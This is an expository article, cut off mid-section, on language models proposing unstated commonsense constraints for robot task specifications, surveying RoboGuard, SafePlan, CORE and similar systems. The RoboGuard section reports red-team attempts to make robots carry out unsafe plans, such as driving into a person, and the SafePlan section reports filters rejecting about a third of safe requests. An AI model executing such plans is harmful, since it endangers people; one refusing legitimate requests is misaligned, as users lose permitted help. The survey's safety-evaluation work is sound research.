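# Using language models to suggest unstated commonsense constraints for formal task specifications

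## What a formal goal leaves out

A formal task specification is a task written in a logic or a planning language, so that a program can decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it. Engineers write them for robots and software agents because a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, can then return a plan that provably meets the specification. This guarantee covers only what the author wrote down, and people leave out most of what anyone else would take for granted. Some researchers now use large language models, whose training text describes many everyday habits and hazards, to suggest the missing conditions.

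*Unstated constraints* are conditions that a specification's author would insist on if asked but did not write down. A language model that suggests them is a *proposer*. A *checker* judges the suggestions and can be a program, a second model or a person.

This problem predates language models. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Another agent, ordered to bring disk use below 90%, does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

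### One order, many correct traces

Take a robot in a care home whose order is to bring hot tea to room 12. Each time it carries out the order it produces a *trace*, the sequence of states it passes through from start to finish. A state amounts to a list of which *atomic propositions* are true at that moment, an atomic proposition being a basic true-or-false statement such as "the robot is in room 12". Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines these with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), and adds operators about time:

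- `G p`: p holds in every state of the trace.
- `F p`: p holds in at least one state, now or later.
- `p U q`: q holds in some state, and p holds in every state before it.
- `p W q`: the same, except that q may never come, in which case p has to hold throughout.

The specification for the tea order is only `F delivered`. Suppose the robot leaves the fridge open after getting milk, carries the steaming cup past a toddler, enters room 12 without knocking and sets the cup down. This trace satisfies the formula because `delivered` is true at the end. A trace in which the robot shuts the fridge, keeps clear of the child and knocks also satisfies it, and LTL has no way to rank one above the other.

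Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023) make the same point about planning in general in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, but note that action costs can still distinguish between two plans that both reach the goal. In the tea example, these costs make things worse. If every action costs one unit, knocking, closing the fridge and taking the other corridor all lengthen the plan, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan always leaves out all three.

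Here are three constraints the author forgot, each with a reading in plain words.

- **The child rule**, `G(holding_hot → ¬near_child)`: at every moment, if the robot is holding something hot, it is not near a child.
- **The knocking rule**, `¬enter W knocked`: the robot does not enter until it has knocked, and if it never knocks it never enters.
- **The fridge rule**, `G(fridge_open → F ¬fridge_open)`: whenever the fridge is open, there is a later moment at which it is closed.

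Even these short formulas do not quite match what a person would mean by them. The knocking rule lapses after the first knock, so a robot that knocked at noon may enter at three without knocking again. If the rule used `U` instead of `W`, the robot would have to knock at some point even if a nurse took the tea from it in the corridor. The fridge rule has no deadline, and on a trace that ends it means only "the fridge is closed at the end". It also stops the robot from finishing while the fridge is open, whoever opened it. Weld and Etzioni had a less strict version of this kind of rule, which they called *restore*. It requires that a condition that was true when the agent got its order be true again when the agent finishes, unless the order itself requires otherwise. Under *restore*, the robot would not have to close a fridge that was already open when it got the order.

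### The same task in a planning language

Many planners take their input in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL problem lists actions with their preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects (what the action changes), together with a starting state and a goal. For a long time the goal was a condition on the final state alone. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the language with constraints on the whole sequence of states. The knocking rule looks like this:

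```
(:goal (delivered tea room12))
(:constraints
   (sometime-before (entered room12) (knocked room12)))
```

In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025), a sequence of states satisfies `sometime-before φ ψ` if, for every state in which φ holds, there is a strictly earlier state in which ψ holds. The LTL version is slightly looser because it allows a knock and an entry to become true in the same state. The child rule becomes an `always` constraint and the fridge rule a `sometime-after` constraint. A plan is valid if the robot can execute each action in turn, the last state meets the goal, and the sequence of states meets every constraint on the list.

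In practice few planners read the constraints field, and Guo, Kingston and Kavraki (2024), in *CaStL*, report that PDDL authors rarely use it either. A common way round this is to compile the constraints away, that is, to rewrite the problem so that an ordinary planner respects them without having any concept of a constraint. One of the two compilers that Mantenoglou and colleagues propose would treat the tea rules as follows:

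- For the child rule, it adds a precondition to each action: the rule must still hold after the action. Stepping into the corridor where the child is playing is then unavailable to a robot with a hot cup.
- For the knocking rule, it adds a bookkeeping fact that becomes true when the robot knocks, and it blocks any action that would bring about `entered` while that fact is false.
- For the fridge rule, it adds a fact that turns false when the fridge opens and true when it closes, and it makes that fact part of the goal.

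PDDL3 also distinguishes *hard* constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, from *soft* ones, which a plan may violate for a stated penalty. The tea task could make the child rule hard and set a penalty of 10 for leaving the fridge open. Gerevini and Long allow constraints in the domain description as well as in the individual problem. They intend the domain constraints for safety conditions and operating procedures that every plan has to respect, so a care home's rule about hot drinks would go there.

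All of this assumes that the domain has a proposition `near_child`. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) observe that people usually design planning domains by hand for a particular task, often without the symbols needed even to represent a side effect. They suspect that this is why research on classical planning has paid so little attention to incomplete goals. Their cautious remedy is to look for the plan that changes the fewest facts apart from those the goal prescribes. Nobody then has to think of the constraints one by one, but this handles only one of the tea rules, closing the fridge. Passing a cup close to a child doesn't change the final state, and if the domain records `knocked` as a fact that stays true, a knock counts as one more change to avoid. A person or a program still has to write down conditions on what happens during the plan.

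### Stated goals and true goals

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give a formal definition of the gap, which they take from Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*. Write $G^H$ for the goal the human stated and $G^*$ for the goal the human really has, each as a set of facts. Let $D^R$ be the robot's domain model (its facts and actions), $I^R$ its starting state, and $\mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R)$ the state that results from executing the action sequence π. The stated goal is misaligned with the true one if there exists a π such that

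$$\mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

In other words, some plan reaches the stated goal but not the true one. Mechergui and Sreedharan also use tea as an example. Their robot makes a cup from the nearest leaves, which happen to be the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard.

Under this definition, a single bad plan is enough to make a specification misaligned, whether or not the planner would ever pick it. Misalignment also depends on the robot and the situation. `F delivered` is a good specification in a building with no children and with doors that nobody minds a robot opening, but the same formula becomes misaligned when the robot moves to the care home. The definition compares only final states, which seems a poor fit for rules about knocking. Mechergui and Sreedharan answer that a constraint on the trajectory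 can be compiled into facts about the goal state. The bookkeeping facts above serve this purpose.

They also argue that people sometimes leave things out of a goal because they forget, but more often because they wrongly imagine how the agent will behave. Nobody asks for tea made *with water*, because nobody imagines tea made without it. In their view, simply asking the goal's author "is that all you want?" is therefore bound to fail. An author who has only ever seen human carers bring tea has never pictured a carer walking in unannounced, and will answer yes in good faith.

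### Translating, grounding and suggesting

Language models can do three different jobs around a formal specification, and success at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

*Translating* means turning a constraint that a person has stated in English into a formula. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), for example, a person states the constraints, GPT-4 writes them as LTL, and an expert verifies the formulas, on the reasoning that reading a formula is easier than writing one. The Safety Chip then converts the formulas into an automaton, a state machine that follows the robot's trace step by step. A second language model plans the robot's actions. If it proposes an action that would break a constraint, the automaton blocks the action, and the planner gets an explanation and tries again.

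The Safety Chip is effective at enforcing the constraints it is given. In simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each, a planning agent with the constraints only in its prompt obeyed them in 56% of runs. With the Safety Chip and expert-verified formulas, the figure was 100%. With unverified formulas, it was 84% in a set of navigation tasks and 94% in tasks that involved handling objects, and the robot also finished fewer tasks because some of the mistranslated constraints interfered with them. A one-letter difference in a formula can cause this. Yang and colleagues' appendix translates "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf" with `W`, while one of their figures translates a similar sentence, about not picking up a pie before putting fish in the fridge, with `U`, which also requires the robot to put the fish away.

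But the 100% is a rate of compliance with constraints that a person had already thought of and supplied, including "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", which is nearly the fridge rule. A perfect translator would turn the tea order into `F delivered`, without the fridge rule.

*Grounding* means working out what a general rule comes to in a particular scene. The care home's handbook may well contain "keep hot drinks away from children", but applying that rule means deciding whether the cup counts as hot, whether the small person by the window counts as a child, and how close is too close, none of which is in the handbook. The system of Guo and colleagues does a limited form of grounding. Given an instruction to visit the rooms that have a bed, starting with the one with the largest bed, GPT-4o first uses a description of the building to rewrite the instruction so that it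 names rooms 02, 05 and 06, with 05 first. In the more complex of their two house environments, adding phrases like "the rooms that have a bed" cut the success rate of a version that extracted everything in one query from 91% to 18%, while the version with a separate step for such phrases stayed at 91%. But there were only eleven trials per condition, and in the simpler of their two kitchens the one-query version did slightly better.

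*Suggesting* means proposing a constraint that nobody stated in any form, as when a model is given `F delivered` and a floor plan and produces the knocking rule. Unlike translating, both grounding and suggesting can add something to a specification that its author left out.

### Missed and spurious constraints

Suppose a model is given the tea task and suggests four constraints: the child rule, the fridge rule, "never enter a resident's room" and "never carry liquids". The author accepts the first two and rejects the others, which are *spurious* constraints. The knocking rule is a *missed* constraint, since the author would have insisted on it and the model did not suggest it. *Precision* is the share of suggestions that the author would accept, here 2 out of 4. *Recall* is the share of unstated constraints that the model suggested, here 2 out of 3.

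Precision is easy to measure if the author is willing to judge each suggested constraint. Recall is harder because it requires a complete list of the constraints the author would have insisted on. The example simply assumes that this list has three items. Real authors have no such list, so experimenters usually have to construct one. Sikes and Sreedharan, for example, delete goals from finished planning problems, then count how many a model restores and how many extra ones it adds.

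The two kinds of error also do different things to the robot. Write Tr(φ) for the set of traces that the robot can produce and that satisfy φ. A trace satisfies φ ∧ c exactly when it satisfies φ and also satisfies c, so

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\varphi \wedge c) = \mathrm{Tr}(\varphi) \cap \mathrm{Tr}(c) \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(\varphi)$$

Adding a clause c can only remove traces, whatever c is. This includes silly clauses and those, like the fridge rule, that give the robot something extra to do. The same holds in PDDL3, where each added constraint is another condition a plan must meet.

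In the tea task, the robot either avoids the child or does not, knocks or does not, and closes the fridge or does not. That makes eight kinds of trace, and `F delivered` allows all of them. Adding the child rule leaves four, adding the fridge rule leaves two, and adding the knocking rule leaves one. The proposer above omitted the knocking rule, so the planner returns the trace without a knock because it is shorter, and nothing flags the omission. If the author had carelessly accepted "never enter a resident's room", no traces would have remained, the planner would have reported that no plan exists, and someone would have looked for the reason.

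A suggestion that the author adds as a further hard clause cannot permit anything the original specification forbade. This does not hold if the model edits the existing formula, since an edit can loosen it. A soft constraint removes no traces and only changes which ones the planner prefers. Removing traces can also lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the child rule closes the main corridor, and the next shortest route to room 12 runs through room 9, where a resident is asleep. `F delivered` always permitted that route, but the planner had no reason to take it until somebody added the child rule.

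## Generating constraints from a task and a scene

To suggest the child rule for the tea order, a language model needs information from both the order, which implies that the robot will carry something hot, and the surroundings, where a child is playing on the robot's route. Neither fact would call for a constraint without the other. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) makes this point about robots that handle objects on a table, whose actions can serve the task and be physically feasible but still be unsafe because some requirements depend on both the task and the scene.

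Several systems therefore give a model a description of the scene and ask it for constraints before there is a plan, or at least without showing it the plan. (Others look for omissions in a finished plan, which is the subject of the next section.)

### RoboGuard: three rules and a map

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which stands between a language model that plans a robot's actions and the robot that carries them out. A separate model, GPT-4o in their experiments, is the proposer. Before the robot starts work, the proposer receives

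- three rules in English: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas;
- a list of the robot's actions with short descriptions, such as `goto` for driving to a region and `inspect` for looking at an object.

While the robot works, the proposer also receives the current map as text, in the form of a graph of regions and objects. A link between two regions means that the robot can drive between them, and a link between an object and a region means that the robot can reach the object from there. The proposer never receives the user's request, so a user cannot word a request to make it drop a rule.

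The proposer applies each rule to the map step by step and returns one or more LTL constraints per rule, each with a reason. Its instructions tell it to build constraints out of the robot's actions, to write as many as the rule needs, and not to be too conservative. If the map shows a person next to region 4, the rule about harm might become `G(¬goto(region_4))`: the robot never drives to region 4. For rules about blocking a passage, the instructions suggest `G(goto(a) → F ¬goto(a))`, which has the same shape as the fridge rule and means that a robot that enters region a must later leave it. RoboGuard then joins everything into one formula, where $\phi^{(i)}$ stands for the constraints that came from rule i:

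$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

From here on, no language model is involved. An ordinary program rewrites the proposed plan as a sequence of propositions, converts $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ into an automaton, as the Safety Chip does with its constraints, and runs the sequence through it. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. If not, the program returns $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ in place of the plan. (Ravichandran and colleagues describe this step as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows, but the algorithm they print is all or nothing.)

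They prove that in this second half, whatever plan the planning model proposes, the program returns one that is safe *as determined by* $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. The proof relies on plans and constraints using the same propositions, so every plan translates into exactly one formula that the program can compare with $\phi_{\text{safe}}$.

The qualification in the theorem matters because, if the proposer writes nothing about the child, a plan that goes past the child still counts as safe. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the inferred formula matches the designer's understanding of what is safe in that setting.

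The researchers tested RoboGuard on only seven kinds of unsafe plans, including driving into a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. Their most effective attempts to get a robot to execute these plans succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. Attempts that used full knowledge of RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the unsafe plans they tried.

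These tests use malicious requests, whereas the person ordering tea only forgot to mention something. But RoboGuard's proposer doesn't see the request, so it would write the same constraints for either person, and the low rate is some evidence that it covers these seven hazards well. That evidence is limited because the same people came up with the three rules and the seven hazards, and a rule against harming anyone was always going to help against a plan to run somebody over. The tests for spurious constraints were also easy. RoboGuard let the robot complete all ten safe tasks, but these were things like inspecting a plant or finding a place to sit, and few would take a robot near a hazard.

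Because the program enforces whatever formula it gets, the remaining failures come from the proposer. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the missed constraints to complexity, for example when a constraint involved time, and to subtle facts about objects. In some experiments the proposer had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. No rule mentions hammers, so the proposer can infer a constraint on the hammer only from what a person might do with it.

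Having the proposer reason step by step before it writes its formulas also makes a large difference. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed this step, the share of unsafe plans that got through in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, increased the share to 25.7%. With step-by-step reasoning, the same change in temperature had no effect. Without it, the proposer both missed constraints and wrote wrong ones.

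RoboGuard mostly does grounding, because a person wrote the rules. But "do not harm anyone" is so general that deriving "keep away from region 4" from it is close to suggesting a constraint. "Respect privacy" covers the knocking rule only if the model links knocking to privacy, and none of the three rules covers the fridge.

### Where the general rules come from

RoboGuard's designers treat its rules as configurable. In a further experiment, they adapted the rules for a disaster-response robot by dropping the privacy rule, because the robot's job is to find people, and adding a rule against obstructing first responders. For a construction-site robot, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas. RoboGuard let only one unsafe behaviour through across the two scenarios. However, a person still had to know that privacy matters less at a disaster and think to add the rule about first responders.

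Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, have models write the rules too. They call a list of such rules a *constitution*. One of their sources is ordinary video of homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing cameras:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks at a harmless frame and proposes an edit that would make it risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
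2. An image generator makes the edit.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture. For each, it writes instructions with good and bad consequences, together with rules that would rule out the bad ones.

A second source of rules is hospital injury reports. Sermanet and colleagues assemble the rules into constitutions of various lengths, then use an automatic process that looks for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule. This raised one generated constitution's agreement with human judgements about which instructions are undesirable from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than using no constitution or constitutions that people wrote.

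That figure describes a model that reads the constitution in its prompt and decides whether an instruction breaks it. This setup has no formula and no separate program to block an action, so a constitution alone gives none of the guarantees of a formal specification. A constitution could supply the first input to a system like RoboGuard, which needs rules in English and enforces the result itself.

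Sermanet and colleagues observe that very short, general constitutions depend more on the alignment of the model applying them than long, specific lists do. The long lists were also more robust when the underlying model was hostile or compromised. RoboGuard has only three general rules, so its proposer likewise relies mostly on its own knowledge. A list of several hundred rules would reduce this reliance somewhat, but Ravichandran and colleagues already expect the proposer to have difficulty with larger maps and rule sets.

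The hospital reports are the most interesting source here because they record real accidents, whether or not a model would have imagined them. Such reports typically include injuries like scalds from hot drinks, but not rudeness that injures nobody, such as a robot entering a room without knocking.

### SafePlan: logic as instructions to a model

*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh et al., 2025) has two stages. It contains far more logical notation than a constitution, but a language model still does all the judging.

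In the first stage, the model decides whether the robot should accept a request. It breaks the request down into actions, people, resources and places, and checks whether the request conflicts with the law and social values, the organisation's policies, or the safety of the individuals involved. In one of the paper's examples, the model should reject a request to pass a cup of hot water to a two-year-old. Obi and colleagues write the criteria as logical formulas, such as "if the resource is unsafe for this person and the action involves it, the request is forbidden", but they use the formulas as a structured prompt, and no program evaluates them. Anything the model does not find forbidden is permitted by default.

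The second stage produces constraints. For each accepted request, the model writes a list of

- *invariants*, which must hold in every state, for example that no object disappears or gets duplicated;
- *preconditions* for each action: to pick up an object, the robot must be at the object's location, have its gripper free and have the skill to pick things up, and the object must exist in the scene;
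- *postconditions*, which describe the state after the action: the robot now holds the object, and the object is no longer where it was.

A second language model gets this list as guidance for writing the robot's code. A model call then compares the code with the list, up to three times, and blocks the code if it finds faults every time. Obi and colleagues express the properties in LTL and say their method avoids "the full complexity of model checking". A model checker examines every possible execution against a formula and either confirms that the formula holds or produces a counterexample. SafePlan doesn't use one, so its verifier's finding that an invariant holds is based only on a language model's reading of the code.

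That opinion is useful for filtering requests, but the filter also rejects many safe ones. Obi and colleagues wrote 621 requests, 127 of them safe and 494 unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted all the safe requests and 61% of the unsafe ones. With SafePlan's first stage, it accepted only 7% of the unsafe requests but rejected 29% of the safe ones. GPT-4o with the same stage rejected 39% of the safe ones. A filter that rejects about a third of legitimate requests would be hard to use in a care home. SafePlan was also worst at blocking unsafe requests on tasks that involve assisting people, where Gemini 1.5 Pro still accepted 29% of them, against 5% for tasks that involve handling objects. Obi and colleagues attribute this to the subtler ethical questions in caring for people.

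There is less evidence for the second stage. On 18 tasks in a simulated home, SafePlan raised the average success rate from 22% to between 84% and 95%. Obi and colleagues chose these tasks because they make models write code that refers to objects not in the scene, uses skills the robot lacks, or mishandles synonyms like "couch" and "sofa". Blocking faulty code counts as a success, and in one of the three categories, two of the three models with SafePlan scored 100% without executing anything. So the experiment supports the claim that written preconditions help a model catch faulty code, but it doesn't test whether the model comes up with conditions that a person would want and had left out.

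### Constraints on a robot's movements

LTL and PDDL represent a robot's behaviour as a sequence of discrete steps. A person steering a robot arm by hand, or a learned controller doing the same, produces a stream of small movements, and a constraint on these movements has to specify which positions are off limits.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. Their main example is a robot arm that carries a cup of water across a desk with a laptop on it. An ordinary collision filter would let the arm pass over the laptop without touching it, but a person would carry the cup around it.

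The system first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images that include depth, and labels the objects in it. The proposer, again GPT-4o, then receives a short description of the scene, the name of the object that the arm is holding, and the names of the objects around it. For the cup and the laptop it returns three kinds of constraint:

- a forbidden spatial relation, here (laptop, above);
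- a level of caution near the object, here "caution";
- whether the arm may rotate what it is holding, here only within limits.

For a dry sponge over the same laptop it returns no restrictions.

The enforcement uses a *control barrier function*, which is a function $h$ of the robot's position that is positive where the robot may be, zero at the border and negative where it may not be. For (laptop, above), the forbidden zone is a column that rises from the laptop. The system allows a movement command $u$ only if

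$$\dot{h}(x, u) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the border, $h$ is large, so it may fall quickly and the arm can move freely. At the border the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ may not fall any further. An arm that starts in the permitted zone therefore stays there. The level of caution changes α. In one demonstration a cautious setting cut the permitted speed of approach at any given distance to a quarter. Forty-five times a second, the filter looks for the command closest to the one the operator gave that meets all the conditions. The limit on rotation is a soft constraint, a penalty on tilting the cup, because a hard limit could leave the filter with no permitted command at all.

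The filter allowed no violations in 40 movements that a person steered. With an ordinary collision filter, the arm was in violation about 42% of the time in a scene with a cup of water near a laptop and books, so the constraints mattered. As with RoboGuard's theorem, though, this result covers only the constraints that the proposer had written.

Brunke and colleagues measured the quality of those constraints separately, against a list of more than 50 that they had drawn up themselves. They tried two ways of asking:

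| Way of asking | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One request for all constraints | 29% | 78% |
| A separate question for each object and relation | 60% | 99% |

The second way works better because the model doesn't have to generate constraints itself. A program goes through every combination of object and relation, and the model only answers whether each one is unsafe. This method is attractive and could be used elsewhere, but it takes many queries. A scene with 17 objects and the system's 12 spatial relations needs 204 questions, and Brunke and colleagues ask each one several times and take the majority answer. They also adjusted their prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the 99% is probably an overestimate. The list it was measured against contains only the kinds of constraints that the system can express, so a constraint of any other kind would count neither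 as found nor as missed.

At 60% precision, two in five constraints are spurious. That seems tolerable here, because an arm can usually go around a column it did not need to avoid. In a small user study, people moving bottles completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter on and 120 with it off.

### CORE: rules from camera images

RoboGuard and the filter from Brunke and colleagues both take a list of labelled objects as input. CORE, presented by Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, instead uses a vision-language model to process images from the robot's camera as it moves. The system is given no map or rules about the place it is in, only one general guideline, such as "follow pedestrian social norms". By contrast, the navigation filter that Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) present in *From Words to Safety* relies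 on a user who knows the place to state the rule in words, for instance that the robot should avoid the swimming pool.

The model's instructions define four spatial operators, `ON`, `NEAR`, `AROUND` and `BETWEEN`, and what each implies for safety. `AROUND` is for objects that signal danger nearby. For a corridor with a wet floor sign, the model might return `ON(floor)` as safe and `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)` as unsafe, along with its reasoning. A segmentation model then finds the floor and sign pixels. CORE subtracts the unsafe pixels from the safe ones, projects the result onto a grid on the ground, and builds a barrier function whose value is the distance to the edge of the safe area. The last step is a filter like the one above, which changes the robot's movement as little as possible.

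Simulated tests in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street covered three kinds of hazard: things to keep well away from, such as a forklift; arrangements that mark a boundary, such as a row of traffic cones; and surfaces that are drivable but inappropriate, such as the grass beside a pavement. Half of the 60 trials sent the robot towards a violation. Across all 60 trials, CORE behaved correctly in 95.0%, and a version given the true rules in advance did so in 98.3%.

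CORE was compared with a version in which a language model wrote the rules before deployment, from the same instructions but without seeing the scene. That version behaved correctly in only 55.0% of trials and prevented 16.6% of the violations. Its generic rules about avoiding signs of hazard helped when there was an obvious warning sign but did little otherwise. This is the clearest evidence so far that a proposer needs the scene as well as general knowledge of what is dangerous. On a physical robot in a laboratory, CORE's rate fell to 86.6%, mostly because it misjudged where hazards were or failed to detect them.

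CORE also has a safety guarantee, which, unlike RoboGuard's theorem, allows for the model missing hazards. Ravichandran and colleagues measured how often the vision-language model recognised unsafe areas in 100 images from their test environments, and used this rate to derive a bound that at least 90% of trajectories stay safe. The bound assumes that the recognition rate carries over and that the system recognises a hazard before the robot is inside it. Some failures violated the second assumption. In 3.3% of trials, the model named the correct constraint only after the robot was already in the wrong place. The model takes about four seconds to answer.

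As with RoboGuard, making the model write out its reasoning helped. Without written reasoning, the share of unsafe areas that the model identified correctly dropped from 85% to 77%, and the share of safe areas from 91% to 61%. But most of the hazards in these tests are marked by something visible, such as a cone that means "keep out". A picture of a closed bedroom door would not show that a resident is getting dressed behind it.

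### Constraints for planners

A planner needs constraints in a form it can search over. *Open-World Task and Motion Planning via Vision-Language Model Generated Constraints* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents OWL-TAMP, which produces such constraints for a planner that chooses both the order of a robot's actions and the exact positions and grips. The model, again GPT-4o, receives an instruction, pictures of the scene, and a list of every action and fact that the planner could reach from the starting state.

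It returns a *plan sketch*, a short list of actions that the plan must contain in that order. The planner may insert other actions anywhere. If the sketch for the tea order were "knock, then enter", OWL-TAMP would encode it with bookkeeping facts, much like the compiled knocking rule in the previous section. Knocking would make `Executed(1)` true, and entering would require `Executed(1)` and make `Executed(2)` true. `Executed(2)` would also become part of the goal, so the robot would have to knock, as it would if the rule used `U`.

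The model also writes constraints on positions as short Python functions. If the instruction is to put a banana near the other fruit and the planner has no definition of "near", the model writes a function that takes a position for the banana and returns true or false. The planner then tries positions until one passes this test and its own collision and reach checks.

OWL-TAMP completed 92% of trials on ten simulated tasks. Most of its constraints serve something the instruction states, so the system is largely translating and grounding instructions. A few tasks leave a requirement unstated. In one, the user wants to pour coffee and asks the robot to set up the cup "so I can do this properly", and the robot must work out that the cup has to be upright. It succeeded in all ten trials of this task.

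The most common failure was an impossible constraint, such as one that required a strawberry to be in the pan and the bowl at the same time. The system could not recover because it cannot revise a constraint once the model has written it. But the planner did report that it had found no plan, and the system reported success without doing what the user meant only once across all tasks. The tasks were not designed to reveal missed constraints.

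A model can also propose preconditions for a classical planner that works from a hand-written domain. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025) gives two examples of preconditions that domains tend to omit: a container must be upright before anything is poured from it, and water must have boiled before it is used to make tea. Adding one of these to an action's definition constrains every plan that uses the action, much as Gerevini and Long intended constraints in the domain description to work.

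The paper is a student project with single demonstrations instead of a systematic evaluation, so it is weak evidence for its general claim that the method yields more valid plans. Its most useful example is a domain for heating soup from which Bachner and Gamliel deliberately removed the action that starts the microwave. The planner reported that the problem had no solution. Given the domain and the error, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified that nothing could make `microwave-on` true and proposed an action to turn the microwave on. The system stores such repairs and reuses them when the same problem comes up, which saves a query to the model but would also repeat a bad repair. The system looks for these repairs only when the planner fails, and a missing child rule would never cause a failure.

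### What the vocabulary rules out

A proposer's constraints can only cover things its formulas can mention. In RoboGuard, the atomic propositions are the robot's actions applied to the items in the map. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a map with two regions and a robot whose only action is `goto`. The full list of propositions is then `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`.

The consequence follows from how LTL works. Write L(τ) for the record of which available propositions are true at each step of the trace τ. If two traces have the same record, then every formula treats them alike:

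$$L(\tau_1) = L(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \left(\tau_1 \models \varphi \iff \tau_2 \models \varphi\right) \quad \text{for every } \varphi$$

If a robot drives past a child along the same route in two traces, carrying hot tea in one and a folded blanket in the other, propositions that describe only where the robot goes give both traces the same record. Any formula over those propositions must then forbid both traces or allow both. The language model proposing constraints therefore has to either miss the constraint on the tea or add a spurious one on the blanket, even if it can correctly predict that hot tea scalds.

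*SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating the safety of robots controlled by language models, includes an example of this. One of its prompts asks a model to turn safety requirements into LTL and allows ten object states: closed, open, on, off, sitting, dirty, clean, lying, plugged in and plugged out. The fridge rule is easy to write with these, but the child rule would need a substitute for "hot", which is not on the list. The prompt also requires exactly one formula for each requirement it receives, so a model that follows it cannot add requirements of its own.

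The table below gives an interpretation of whether four systems could express the three tea rules, using the vocabularies set up in their papers. Nobody has tested the systems on these rules.

| System | A constraint can mention | Child rule | Knocking rule | Fridge rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | actions on regions and objects in the map | only as a ban on going near the child, with or without tea | no, there is no action for knocking | no, there is no action for closing a door |
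| Brunke and colleagues' filter | a labelled object in one of 12 relations to what the arm holds, caution, rotation | yes, if the map labels the child | no | no |
| CORE | a kind of object with one of four spatial operators | only as an area to avoid around the child | no | no |
| OWL-TAMP | actions in order, and generated tests on positions | for the positions that the tests cover | yes, if the robot has an action for knocking | yes, if the robot has an action for closing the door |

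CORE and the filter can't express the knocking rule because their constraints describe where the robot may be, and the rule is about the order of events. Ravichandran and colleagues name temporal constraints as a possible extension of CORE.

Even when the vocabulary has the right terms, an object has to be in the map before the proposer can write a constraint about it. In one test of RoboGuard on the real robot, the map was empty at the start and the proposer wrote no constraints. It wrote one to protect a person only after the robot had found that person and added them to the map. This works if the robot detects people from far enough away, but no constraint protects a child who runs out from behind a door until the child is added to the map. Brunke and colleagues' filter has a different problem. It gives every object the closest label from a fixed list of 200 categories, so when an object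 is not on the list, the proposer reasons about the wrong thing.

Some of these systems loosen the limit. CORE's vision-language model can name any kind of object it sees, and its segmentation model then tries to locate those objects, so only the four operators are fixed. In OWL-TAMP, the model can define a missing concept such as "near" as a Python function. Bachner and Gamliel's system can add an action to the domain, although the robot then needs a skill that performs it.

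These constraints only help if the system has the information needed to check them. OWL-TAMP's functions work from the positions and shapes of objects. A function could test whether a cup of tea is within a metre of a child, but not whether the tea is hot, unless something records the temperature or somebody decides that tea always counts as hot.

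## Finding omissions by looking at plans

An author looking for what is missing from `F delivered` has to imagine the ways a robot might deliver tea and decide which would be unacceptable. A concrete plan makes this easier. Someone who reads "take the cup, go down the main corridor, open the door of room 12, put the cup down" can compare each step with what a considerate person would do, and may notice that the robot opens the door without knocking. A language model given the plan can make the same comparison.

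Plans are better at exposing omissions than at ruling them out. A specification is misaligned if it allows even one bad plan, so finding a good plan does not show that the specification is complete.

Researchers have used two kinds of plan as evidence of omissions. One is the plan the author expected the robot to follow. If that plan includes a knock, which `F delivered` does not require, the author probably wants something that the formula leaves out. The other is the plan the robot would actually carry out, which may include something the author never pictured, such as walking past the child.

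### The plan the author expected

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can work back from an expected plan to the goals behind it. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains: stacking blocks, making and serving sandwiches, delivering packages by truck, sending out planetary rovers, and pointing satellites. Each goal consisted of two to six *predicates*, single facts such as "block 5 is on block 1". They then made two copies of every problem and changed both:

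- From the robot's copy, they deleted between one and five of the goal predicates at random.
- To the starting state of the human's copy, they added two to four random facts, so that the human wrongly believes part of the work is already done.

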